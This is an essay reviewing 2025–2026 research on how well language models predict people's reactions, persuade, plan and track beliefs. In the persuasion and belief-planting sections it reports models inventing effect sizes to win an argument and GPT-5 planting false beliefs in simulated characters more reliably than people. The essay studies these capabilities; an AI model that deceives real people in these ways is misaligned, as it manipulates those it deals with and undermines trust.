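Bojic, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *LLM Agents Predict Social Media Reactions but Do Not Outperform Text Classifiers*. They surveyed 1,511 people in Serbia and recorded each person's reactions to 56 real posts. From the survey answers they wrote personas, descriptions that tell a model whom to imitate, covering traits such as age, region, politics and trust in institutions. They wrote each persona at three levels of detail and had 27 models predict each person's reaction to each post, which produced about 6.85 million predictions.

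In the first part of the study, the models chose among five reactions: like, dislike, comment, share or no reaction. They were right 70.7% of the time, and the best model was 13 percentage points more accurate than the worst. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how common each reaction was, because if most people ignore most posts, a model can score well by always predicting no reaction.

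The second part avoided this problem by allowing only "like" or "dislike" and scoring the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

If the goal is to detect dislikes, $TP$ is the number of dislikes the model predicted correctly, $FN$ the number of dislikes it predicted as likes, $TN$ the number of likes it predicted correctly, and $FP$ the number of likes it predicted as dislikes. A perfect score is 1, and a model whose predictions don't distinguish likes from dislikes scores 0.

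Suppose 100 reactions include 80 likes and 20 dislikes. A model that always predicts "like" is right 80% of the time, but its coefficient is 0 by convention. Another model correctly predicts 8 of the 20 dislikes but mistakes 10 likes for dislikes. It is right only 78% of the time, but its coefficient is 0.29 because its predictions partly distinguish dislikes from likes. The best language model in the study, GPT-5.2, also scored 0.29, which shows real but limited skill.

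The simple program scored 0.36. It used TF-IDF, which converts a text into numbers, giving the most weight to words that are frequent in that text and rare in others. A standard statistical model then learned which words went with likes or dislikes. According to *Can you out-predict the AI?*, the study's interactive website, this program was also far better calibrated than the language models. The language models did beat baselines that had only demographic data.

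Bojic and colleagues conclude that the useful information lies in the words of the posts and personas, and that imitating a person adds nothing special. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't quite establish it. The classifier had learned from thousands of real reactions in the same study, while the language models had seen none, so a language model may have gained something from imitation and still done worse than the classifier. The result does show that anyone with a record of past reactions should try a simple classifier before paying to simulate people.

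Richer personas barely helped, and *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that they could reduce accuracy. When models predicted click rates for marketing emails, they were 70% accurate with personas that gave only age and gender, 58.57% with detailed model-generated customer profiles, and 50% with ordinary prompting. Those percentages fit 49, 41 and 35 correct answers out of 70, so the simple personas may have produced only eight more correct answers than the detailed ones. But the same pattern appeared when the models predicted engagement with companies' social media posts.

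### Why averages are easier

Part of the contrast between the two studies would remain even if a model understood people perfectly. A person's answer to a survey question can be divided into three parts:

$$Y_i=\mu+b(x_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average answer, $b(x_i)$ is the adjustment for what the forecaster knows about person $i$, such as her age and politics, and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else, including her mood and whatever happened to her that morning. Suppose $\varepsilon_i$ has a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale. A forecaster who knows the first two parts exactly will still typically miss an individual's answer by about 20 points. In the average of 400 people, the third part mostly cancels out, leaving a typical error of $20/\sqrt{400}$, or 1 point.

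The third part also limits how high a correlation can go. If the traits in a persona account for 10% of the variance in people's answers, no forecast based only on those traits can have a correlation above $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.32, with individuals' answers. The same forecast could still predict the averages of large groups almost perfectly. So the correlations of 0.85 in the first study and 0.29 in the second don't show that language models are three times as skilled at predicting groups as individuals. The exact limit for the Serbian posts is unknown, but it was at least 0.36, because the classifier reached that correlation.

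Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, offer a way to measure what a model's general knowledge is worth when predicting individuals. They train a conventional statistical model on more and more real data until its error is as low as the language model's:

$$N^{*}=\min\{N: e_N\le e_{\text{LLM}}\}$$

The equivalent sample size $N^{*}$ is the smallest number of observations the conventional model needs for its expected error $e_N$ to fall to the language model's error $e_{\text{LLM}}$. Gao and colleagues used a long-running survey of American households. They gave the language model a persona, for example a married 37-year-old engineer in Tennessee with one child, and asked whether he owned or rented his home. The equivalent sample size was about 600 for home ownership and about 20 for hourly wages. These are facts about people's circumstances rather than their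 reactions, but the measure would work just as well for reactions, and it would make the comparison with Bojic and colleagues' classifier fairer.

A forecaster can raise the limit by learning more about the particular person. Someone who has shared an office with a colleague for a year knows that she hates surprises, which no list of her demographic traits would reveal. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn in this way, using games in which a player's choices reflect motives such as greed or dislike of risk. The best models predicted players' actions nearly as accurately as people did. But they didn't improve over repeated rounds, and when the same player appeared in a different game, they didn't apply what the earlier choices had revealed. In Cuzzolin's terms, the models had a usable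 $m$ but a faulty $f$.

Giving models personal information in advance has not solved the problem either. Some researchers build "digital twins", models that imitate a specific person using data about them. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a recent study in which such twins did not yet reproduce the views of the people they imitate. A coding agent that works with the same developer for months could draw on a richer record than most twins have.

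### The shape of the responses

A model can predict a group's average response correctly and still misjudge how its members will react. Suppose ten employees rate a plan from 1 to 7, and five give it a 1 while the other five give it a 7. A model that simulates ten employees who all answer 4 gets the average right but every individual rating wrong. A manager who relied on it would expect indifference, when half the employees strongly oppose the plan.

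Researchers measure this kind of error with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the predicted answers would have to move to match the real ones. In the example, every answer has to move 3 points. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) used this measure on nine experiments about business decisions. In one of them, people playing shopkeepers ordered too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one. Language models often matched both the direction and the statistical significance of such effects. But the spread of their answers was often wrong, and they missed the extreme answers and separate clusters found in human decisions.

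Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the mismatch in some experiments and increased it in others. Adjusting the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words helped more consistently. None of the models was a dedicated reasoning model, so newer models might do better.

Simulated opinion surveys have a related problem. In the Pew Research Center report *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) finds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. This resembles a stereotype in which young people all agree with each other and disagree with old people.

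*Consistently Wrong* (research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Steffen Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves and generated 21 simulated versions of it. The simulated samples could agree closely with one another without matching the human ones equally well, so running the simulation again won't reveal the error.

### Training on past experiments

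If the trouble is that models have learned how people write rather than how they answer surveys, training on survey answers should help. Kolluri and colleagues built a dataset, SocSci210, from 210 social science experiments, with 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people. Each entry contains a participant's demographic traits and experimental condition, the question, and the answer. They fine-tuned two fairly small open models on the dataset and named the results Socrates.

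The stronger version, with 14 billion parameters, predicted the distribution of answers in entirely new studies 26% better than the same model without the extra training, and 13% better than GPT-4o. The published conference version of the paper, by Kolluri and colleagues, puts the first figure at 36%. These percentages are reductions in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted distribution is from the actual one. Guessing uniformly gives a distance of about 0.2, while random variation in the human data means that even an excellent model can't be expected to get much below 0.1. If a model started at 0.18, a 26% improvement would bring it to about 0.13, which is a large part of the possible improvement.

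The gains were greater when the model was trained on part of the same study. Training on some of an experiment's conditions improved predictions for the remaining conditions by 71%, and training on some of its questions improved predictions for the remaining questions by 49%. A company that trains a model on test results for ten versions of an announcement should therefore get a better forecast for an eleventh version than for an announcement about something new.

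Kolluri and colleagues also found that the best training method depended on the goal. Training the model to reproduce people's answers gave the best predictions of how answers were distributed across a group. Showing it pairs of answers and training it to prefer the one that fit the person and condition gave the most accurate predictions for individuals. The two goals may conflict. If 70% of the people who fit a description answer "yes", the best guess for each of them is "yes", but a model that always guesses "yes" predicts that nobody in the group will answer "no".

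### Groups that talk to each other

Everything so far concerns people who answer alone, but many decisions come out of a discussion. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated such discussions with GPT-4o, based on three foreign-policy experiments from 2022. The experiments tested whether people accept more risk when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved, whether they read hostile intent into a damaging military incident, and whether they like a proposal less when it comes from an adversary. Participants had made these judgements alone, in groups of equals, or as advisers to a leader who made the final decision.

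The simulated individuals reproduced the human result in all three experiments. In the groups, the simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons. Zhu and colleagues think this is good enough to help researchers choose which treatments to test on real groups. They also found that adding the simulated answers to a small, unrepresentative human sample sometimes improved the estimate of an effect, even though the simulated effect was the wrong size.

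Getting five of six directions right is only modest evidence, because someone tossing a coin for each would get at least five right about 11% of the time. The effects are also famous and were probably in GPT-4o's training data. More importantly, discussion did not significantly weaken any of the three biases in the original human experiments, so a forecaster who ignored the discussion and repeated the prediction for individuals would have done about as well. A better test would use cases in which discussion changes people's minds.

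### Missing the people who object

Bojic and colleagues' models correctly predicted 67.9% of reactions to positively framed posts but only 54.8% of reactions to negatively framed ones, and the gap persisted across models and prompts. *Can you out-predict the AI?* describes this as a positivity bias and warns that it is a problem because people run simulations largely to anticipate backlash. The figures suggest that the models are least reliable where there is conflict, but they don't directly measure how many objections the models missed, since people often like a post that complains about something they also dislike.

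Training language models to be assistants may partly explain why they simulate people inaccurately. When researchers simulate arguments on social media, the participants often drift towards agreement instead of staying polarised as real users do. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, attributes this mainly to training models to be helpful. Instructing a model to play an angry voter may not fully override that training.

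When a system is deciding whether to act, missing an objection is often worse than asking an unnecessary question. In the office example, it wastes six times as much time.

A system can also miss dissent without being biased. Suppose ten colleagues use the settings file, and each independently has a 0.3 chance of objecting to the rename. Each colleague will most likely accept it, so a simulator that reports only the most likely reaction for each person will predict no objections. It will be right about seven of the ten on average, but the chance that at least one person objects is $1-0.7^{10}$, or 97%.

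The agent would do better to ask for the probability that each colleague will object. Even if a positivity bias lowered every probability from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of at least one objection among the ten would still be 65%. If messaging all ten takes 5 minutes and prevents a 30-minute dispute, the message is worth sending whenever that chance is above about 17%.

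## Changing what another person believes

A message about the renamed key is useful only if it changes what the ten colleagues believe. To write a good one, the agent has to work out what they already know, what they care about and what they will do after reading it. This skill is called planning theory of mind. The story tests can't measure it because the model never has to act on its answers.

Two 2026 experiments on whether language models can change what others believe had almost opposite results. In the first, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did no better than chance at persuading a target whose knowledge and preferences it didn't know. In the second, GPT-5, which came out less than four months after o3, planted beliefs in other characters more reliably than people did.

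### A game of selective telling

Moore, Cooper and colleagues introduced a game called MindGames in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025). They tested o3 on it in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (February 2026).

A persuader sends a target up to eight messages, trying to get it to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect three things, such as a school's budget, its students' choice of food and animal welfare. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of the three. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target is missing four of them. It scores each proposal like this:

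$$V(p)=\sum_{a}v_a\,e_{p,a}$$

Here $v_a$ is 1 if the target likes attribute $a$, −1 if it dislikes it and 0 if it doesn't care. The effect $e_{p,a}$ is 1 if proposal $p$ raises the attribute, −1 if it lowers it and 0 otherwise. The target adds up only the effects it knows about and chooses the proposal with the highest total. If proposals tie, it sticks with the one it preferred first.

In this invented game, the target likes all three things, and the persuader wants the school to choose A. A question mark means the target doesn't know that effect at the start.

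| Proposal | Budget | Choice | Animal welfare | Score at the start | After two facts | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: meat-free menu | +1 ? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: smaller meat portions | +1 ? | 0 | +1 ? | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C: longer menu | −1 ? | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C. If the persuader mentions only that a meat-free menu saves money, A ties with C and the target stays with C. If the persuader adds that a longer menu costs more, the target prefers A. But if the persuader also explains that smaller portions save money and help animals, the target prefers B. To get the target to choose A, the persuader therefore has to disclose two of the missing facts and withhold the other two.

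The facts needed to persuade a target depend on what the target values. If this target didn't care about the budget, it would stay with C after hearing both facts. An ordinary sales pitch, which praises A and criticises C, wins the invented game because the target has ordinary preferences. It often fails in MindGames, where a target may dislike animal welfare or public trust.

Each experiment had two versions. In the revealed version, the persuader could see what the target knew and liked. In the hidden version, it had to find this out, most obviously by asking.

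For a baseline, the researchers imagined a persuader that discloses facts at random. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two are harmful and five are already known to the target. After $n$ random picks, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is:

$$P_{\text{win}}=\left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^{n}\left[1-2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^{n}+\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^{n}\right]$$

The first factor is the chance of never picking a harmful fact, and the bracket is the chance of picking both needed facts from the other seven. Their product is highest at six picks, at 0.221 × 0.340, or about 7.5%.

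### Three kinds of target

In the first experiment, the target was a program that followed the scoring rule exactly. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything, and rhetoric had no effect on it. In the second, people played the target with preferences the researchers assigned. In the third, people kept their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

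| Target | Human persuader, hidden | Human persuader, revealed | o3, hidden | o3, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 22% | 6% | 65% |
| People with assigned preferences | 34% | 35% | 51% | 66% |
| People with their own preferences | 37% | 54% | 43% | 94% |

People did far better than o3 against the program in the hidden version, but far worse in the revealed version. When the targets were human, o3 succeeded more often than people did in both versions, but the difference was statistically significant only in the revealed version.

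Some of these figures rest on few games. The 94% is 17 out of 18 games, because the researchers dropped 65 of o3's 83 games in this condition. They dropped any game in which the target's first choice, before any messages, didn't fit that person's preferences. o3 still led in the revealed version when they included the dropped games.

One of o3's hidden games against the program, on AI policy, shows how o3 tended to lose. In its first message, o3 disclosed four effects and argued that proposal A would speed up development and increase public trust. It made much the same argument in the next two messages. It didn't ask whether the target liked those things until the fourth message, and the target disliked both. o3 later made up sizes for the effects, although effects in the game have no sizes, so that A would seem best, and the program gave its stock reply.

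In hidden games against the program, o3 disclosed an average of 5.3 facts per game and asked 4.7 times what the program knew or liked. People disclosed an average of 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 times.

### Why people were easier to persuade

The researchers also calculated what the program would have chosen after each conversation with a human target. In the hidden version of the second experiment, o3 persuaded 51% of the people, but the same conversations would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 34% and 2%. So disclosing exactly the right facts explains little of the success of either o3 or the human persuaders.

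The human targets also chose carefully. Judged by their assigned preferences, they almost never chose worse than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose better. Politeness probably explains part of the result. When two proposals look equally good, the program keeps its first choice, while a person may go along with the other player because they lose nothing by it. People also volunteer what they want. In this condition, o3 made an average of only 0.4 enquiries per game and still won half the games.

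In the third experiment, a persuader could also try to change what the target valued. In one conversation, o3 seems to have tried this by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems.

A model's success at persuading someone is therefore poor evidence that it understands them. An agent that behaves like o3 might persuade a colleague to accept the rename without finding out that her script needs the old name.

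### Causal and associative theory of mind

The team explains the results against the program by distinguishing two kinds of theory of mind. Associative theory of mind predicts behaviour from cues. For example, someone who has learned that people look for things where they last saw them can predict where Sally will look without considering her beliefs. Causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, so it also covers what would happen if somebody changed them. If Anne tells Sally what is in the box, Sally will look there instead.

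*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* argues that people have both kinds of theory of mind and that o3 may have only the associative kind. An associative system should do well when it is given the target's preferences and badly when it has to discover them, which is how o3 performed.

The results fit this account, but I don't think they require it. Even the revealed version is hard to win by association. To win the school game, a persuader has to hold back the advantages of smaller portions because the target would like them, so it has to predict what the target would choose if it knew about them. A rule that predicts this correctly (the target picks whatever looks best, given what it knows and likes) is a small causal model, at least of this very simple target. o3 won 65% of those games, three times the human rate.

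The team's own earlier experiments point the same way. Moore and colleagues found that o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, won 78% of revealed games but only about 20% of hidden ones. They then changed the hidden game so that on every turn the model had to choose explicitly between disclosing information and asking about the target's mental state. In this format it won 80% of games. There were only 20 games, but the increase is far too large to be luck. A choice between two options could hardly have given o1-preview a causal model of the target, so it seems to have lacked the idea of asking first rather than the causal model itself.

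Moore and colleagues argue that knowing what to ask is an essential part of theory of mind, and the menu removed the need for that. The objection is fair, but the result with the menu still suggests that the model has an ability it doesn't use without a prompt, rather than lacking the ability, much like the knowledge that models used when reminded in SimpleToM. However, a hint in the instructions that the model might want to ask about preferences led to more questions but didn't improve its success rate, which fits this reading less well.

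The models' difficulty may not be specific to reasoning about minds. In another variant, Moore and colleagues described the target as an automated system, avoiding words like "think" and "believe", and reported no comparable improvement. A model that is bad at gathering information before it acts would fail in both settings. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the same results could come from limits on multi-step planning or working memory, or from the target breaking the normal rules of conversation by volunteering nothing.

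Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so another approach is to look inside the model. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model. They studied its attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They ran the model on two versions of a story, copied one head's output from the first run into the second, and measured how much the answer changed. They found a group of heads in the middle layers that detect whether a belief no longer matches the world. Later heads then retrieve either the old location or the new one.

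The middle heads had the same function for out-of-date photographs, like those in Zaitchik's control task, and for variables in Python code. If a programmer copies a list and then changes the original, the copy keeps its old contents, much as Sally keeps her old belief. When Sahin and colleagues added the signal from the photograph stories to the belief stories, the answers shifted at least as much as they did with the signal from the belief stories themselves.

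The model is doing more than repeating answers to familiar Sally-Anne stories, because the same signal works for photographs and code. But a signal that detects outdated records in general isn't a model of how beliefs and desires together produce actions. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has some processing specific to beliefs, and they studied answers to questions, not persuasion.

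### Planting beliefs without talking

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, published by Ben Slater and colleagues in June 2026, tests whether models can change beliefs without conversation. In the test, NCP-ExploreToM, a model receives a list of goals, including what certain characters should believe at the end. It then moves people and objects between rooms, puts objects in containers or changes their settings to meet those goals.

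For example, one goal is for Olivia to believe that the laptop is in the break room while she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is actually in reception. One solution is to move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception while she can't see it. The model has Anne's role in the Sally-Anne story. Harder tasks involve beliefs about other people's beliefs, or require the model to satisfy two or three goals at once.

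The researchers wrote 120 goals and set each one in five different places, including a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception, which made 600 tasks. Each of the six models attempted every task. Forty people did 15 tasks each, so every task has one human attempt.

Each task also has a question-and-answer version, in which the model reads a story where the goal comes about and answers questions about where everything is and who believes what. It passes only if every answer is correct. The percentages below follow from the paper's counts and statistics.

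| | True-belief goals | False-belief goals | Questions about the false-belief goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| People | 89% | 55% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, almost matched people on goals that involved only true beliefs, but it achieved only one of the 440 goals that involved a false belief. A model can probably achieve many true-belief goals by making the listed facts true while everyone is in the room, without tracking who knows what. The false-belief goals are therefore the ones that test planning, and GPT-5 achieved 80% of them.

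Slater and colleagues see the better results on true beliefs as a good sign for safety, because misleading people seems to be harder than informing them. This is less reassuring for GPT-5, which did only 8 percentage points better on true beliefs than on false ones, compared with 34 points for people. The test also can't show whether GPT-5 would choose to mislead anyone, because its instructions specified which beliefs to produce.

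The comparison with people depends somewhat on how they took the test. People did worse than expected in a text-only pilot, so the researchers gave participants a version in which they could drag characters and objects around the screen. They also excluded anyone who failed two practice tasks. Specialists with more at stake might do better than these participants, who earned about £7 for a 50-minute session.

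GPT-5's pass rate typically varied by about 5 percentage points across the five settings, compared with 1 point for people. This is only weak evidence that GPT-5 is less consistent than people, because with 120 tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce swings of 3 or 4 points. The setting did somewhat affect the models as a group, which did worse on the same goals at the wedding reception and better in the hotel. A system that tracks only who saw what should do equally well in every setting.

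Sonnet, Opus and Gemini did much better at answering questions about a situation than at acting in it, as researchers usually expect, but GPT-5 showed no clear difference. It achieved 74 false-belief goals but failed the question versions of them, and for another 62 it passed only the question version. The researchers suggest that training models as agents may have suited GPT-5 to the agent format. Another possible reason is that a model that acts can choose a simple route to the goal, while a model that answers questions has to follow whatever story it receives.

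### What the models had to find out

The two studies' results largely agree when the two versions of MindGames are considered separately. In NCP-ExploreToM, the model has the rules by which characters form beliefs and information about what each has seen, and the characters go wherever it sends them. It has to plan, but it doesn't need to find out anything about them. That makes the task similar to the revealed version of MindGames, which o3 also played well. In the hidden version, the persuader also has to notice that it lacks information about the target and get it. A coding agent has to do the same whenever a user's request leaves something out.

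The model tested could also matter, because GPT-5 is newer than o3 and neither study tested both. But differences between models can't explain why o1-preview and o3 each did well in one version of MindGames and badly in the other. A later release also doesn't guarantee success, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after GPT-5 and achieved only 48% of the false-belief goals.

A third test, *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It placed small teams of agents in a simulated house and gave them household tasks. Each agent could enter only some rooms, had private information and could send only a few messages, so it had to work out which of its facts another agent needed.

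In one task, the first agent knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43, in a kitchen it couldn't enter. The second agent knew where the frame was but not where it should go. The first agent spent 15 turns on other jobs without telling anyone about the cabinet. Meanwhile, the second guessed cabinet 40 and sent the third agent there with the frame. The first agent didn't pass on the right number until the episode was almost over.

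Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to breakdowns of this kind, in which agents withheld facts, sent them to the wrong partner or asked a partner to enter a forbidden room. The tasks were feasible, since the researchers had kept only those that agents could complete when everyone had all the private information. This filter is much like the revealed version of MindGames.

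On the standard set of tasks, o3 succeeded in 12.5% of runs, GPT-5.4 (a successor to GPT-5) in 17.5%, and Gemini Flash, the best model, in 42.5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's 80%, because a household simulation involves many other difficulties. But they suggest that GPT-5's success at planting beliefs didn't carry over to working out unprompted who needed to know what, even in a later model of the same family.

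The paper's main result comes from a harder set of tasks. None of the seven models completed any of these tasks in all three attempts, although they answered about 45% of questions about their partners' knowledge correctly. Juneja and colleagues take this as a sharp gap between reporting beliefs and acting on them. I put less weight on it because the program that wrote the harder tasks worked mostly from examples that leading models had failed to complete, which selects for tasks that models fail but not for questions they answer wrongly. Three successes in a row were also unlikely, since the best success rate for a single attempt was 8.3%, which would produce them about once in 1,700 tasks if all tasks were equally hard. On the standard set, Gemini Flash did better at the tasks than at the questions, where it scored 27.5%.

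### Models from late 2026

Both o3 and GPT-5 date from 2025. The best evidence on newer models comes from *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6.1 Sol in October 2026. One of its tasks was again household teamwork in which people have seen different things. Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol each completed 95% of 40 cases, and Gemini completed 92.5%. Giving these models a correct list of everyone's beliefs made little difference, but it raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, from 55% to 75%.

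In the other task, five people had to fit five meetings into sixteen slots, and some of them didn't know that certain appointments could no longer move. The model had to produce the best schedule from one person's point of view, even if that person was wrong about somebody's calendar. Claude identified people's beliefs correctly every time, but only 69% of its schedules were the best available given those beliefs, compared with 100% of Gemini's and 81% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. When Yin and colleagues supplied the beliefs in words, Claude improved only to 77%. Much of its difficulty was therefore in finding the best schedule rather than in understanding what people knew.

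These models are clearly better at acting on what others know than the 2025 results suggest. But they had a full record of events, from which they could work out what each person had seen. Nobody seems to have published results for them on the hidden version of MindGames, where the model has no such record and has to think of asking.

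## Planning benchmarks

Claude Opus 5.5's trouble with the meeting schedules was mostly with planning, or finding actions that lead from the present situation to a goal. Planning takes some foresight, because a move allowed now can make a later one impossible.

A planning benchmark tests this with puzzles that a computer can mark. Each puzzle has a start state, a goal and a list of actions. An action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the changes it makes. The solver returns a plan, and a program called a checker runs through it one action at a time:

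$$s_t=\gamma(s_{t-1},a_t)$$

Here $s_{t-1}$ is the state before action $a_t$, and $\gamma$ gives the state after it. If a precondition fails, $\gamma$ is undefined. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold and the final state meets the goal. The function $\gamma$ is a world model in the narrow sense, and most planning benchmarks give the solver a complete description of it.

### A plan that reads well

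The best-known puzzle is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges stacks of lettered blocks. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists the hand's four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, and unstack it. The hand holds one block at a time and can't lift a block with another on top of it.

Suppose C sits on A, and B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A solver might suggest building from the bottom up:

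| Step | Action | What it requires | Is it allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up B | Empty hand, nothing on B | Yes |
| 2 | Stack B on C | B in the hand, nothing on C | Yes |
| 3 | Pick up A | Empty hand, nothing on A | No, C is on A |
| 4 | Stack A on B | A in the hand, nothing on B | Never reached |

The plan would work if all three blocks started on the table, but here it leaves A at the bottom of a pile of three. A valid plan first unstacks C and puts it on the table, then follows the same four steps. A solver that only checks whether its next move is allowed won't detect the problem until step 3.

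### The claim that language models cannot plan

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published PlanBench, which tests language models on Blocksworld and other classical planning puzzles written in ordinary English. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) summarise this line of work in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They report that the models' plans often looked plausible but failed when checked. Prompts to reason step by step helped in Blocksworld only when they were written narrowly for the problem. Plans improved with feedback from a reliable checker but got worse when models were asked to criticise their own work.

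The most damaging result came from Mystery Blocksworld, which renames the puzzle's objects and their properties but keeps the rules (*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, 2026). If "pick up" became "attack", for instance, the same sequence of moves would still solve the puzzle. The new names wouldn't affect a conventional planning program, but language models did much worse with them. The models seemed to rely more on the familiar words than on the rules. Several research groups concluded that language models cannot plan, and some proposed using them only to suggest plans for an outside checker to accept or reject.

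Reasoning models did much better but remained unreliable on large or disguised problems. OpenAI's o1-preview recognised only 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems as unsolvable.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) then used much harder problems. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps. The new test had 360 newly generated problems in eight domains from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. It also included a disguised version of each problem, in which random strings replaced the names. The table gives the number solved.

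| Solver | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the ordinary problems than Scorpion Maidu, the planner that won its track of the 2023 competition. On the altered version, GPT-4.1 showed the collapse reported for earlier models, falling from 20 problems solved to none, while Gemini solved only 14 fewer.

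Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the disguised domains. It identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, from the structure of the rules alone. But the scores give no sign that it was remembering solutions to familiar puzzles. When the domains were disguised, it solved seven fewer problems in the four it recognised (97, down from 104) and seven fewer in the four it never recognised (134, down from 141).

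The unqualified claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date. An outside checker is still useful because a language model may return an invalid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues needed a checker to filter these out. The planning programs also need far less computing power than the language models, since they run on a single processor core, often for only seconds.

A model with a high overall score can still be better at some parts of planning than others. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 11 open models on eight types of question about planning problems. Some concern a single step, such as whether the hand can pick up block A now. Others concern the whole problem, such as which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan. In the three-block puzzle, one such fact is that nothing is on A.

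Larger models that reasoned at length did better on the single-step questions but hardly better on the others. The global questions are the ones that would have exposed the fault in the three-block plan before anyone moved a block. A statistical model that multiplies local and global ability fitted the results best. Under it, a solver with a 0.9 chance of getting the local part right and a 0.2 chance on the global part succeeds only 18% of the time. Giving the language models files for listing dead ends and visited states raised overall accuracy for only one of eight. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so frontier models may not share the weakness.

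### When nobody explains the rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 and describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. PlanBench supplies the rules, but ARC-AGI-3 does not explain what the cells represent, what the keys do or how to win. The player has to build a world model by acting and then plan with it.

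The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs:

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the model's number of actions and $h$ is the median number among people who finished the level. A model that needs twice the median gets 25%, and the foundation caps the credit for using fewer actions than the median. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for a fifteenth of the score, so a model that finished just that level of every game in the median number of actions would score 6.7%. At launch, the best frontier model scored 0.50%.

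Squaring the ratio sharply lowers the scores of players who rely on blind trial and error. Players do well by working out what a move will do before making it, so the score measures foresight better than a completion rate would.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% and 100% in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%.

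The two setups differ in what the model remembers. In the standard setup, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. In July, OpenAI found that these two settings tripled an earlier model's score (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 35.2% in the standard one. So the 30-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra seems to arise mainly because the model loses track of what it has already worked out. Human players also remember their earlier thoughts, so the higher score is probably the better guide to what the model can foresee in the games.

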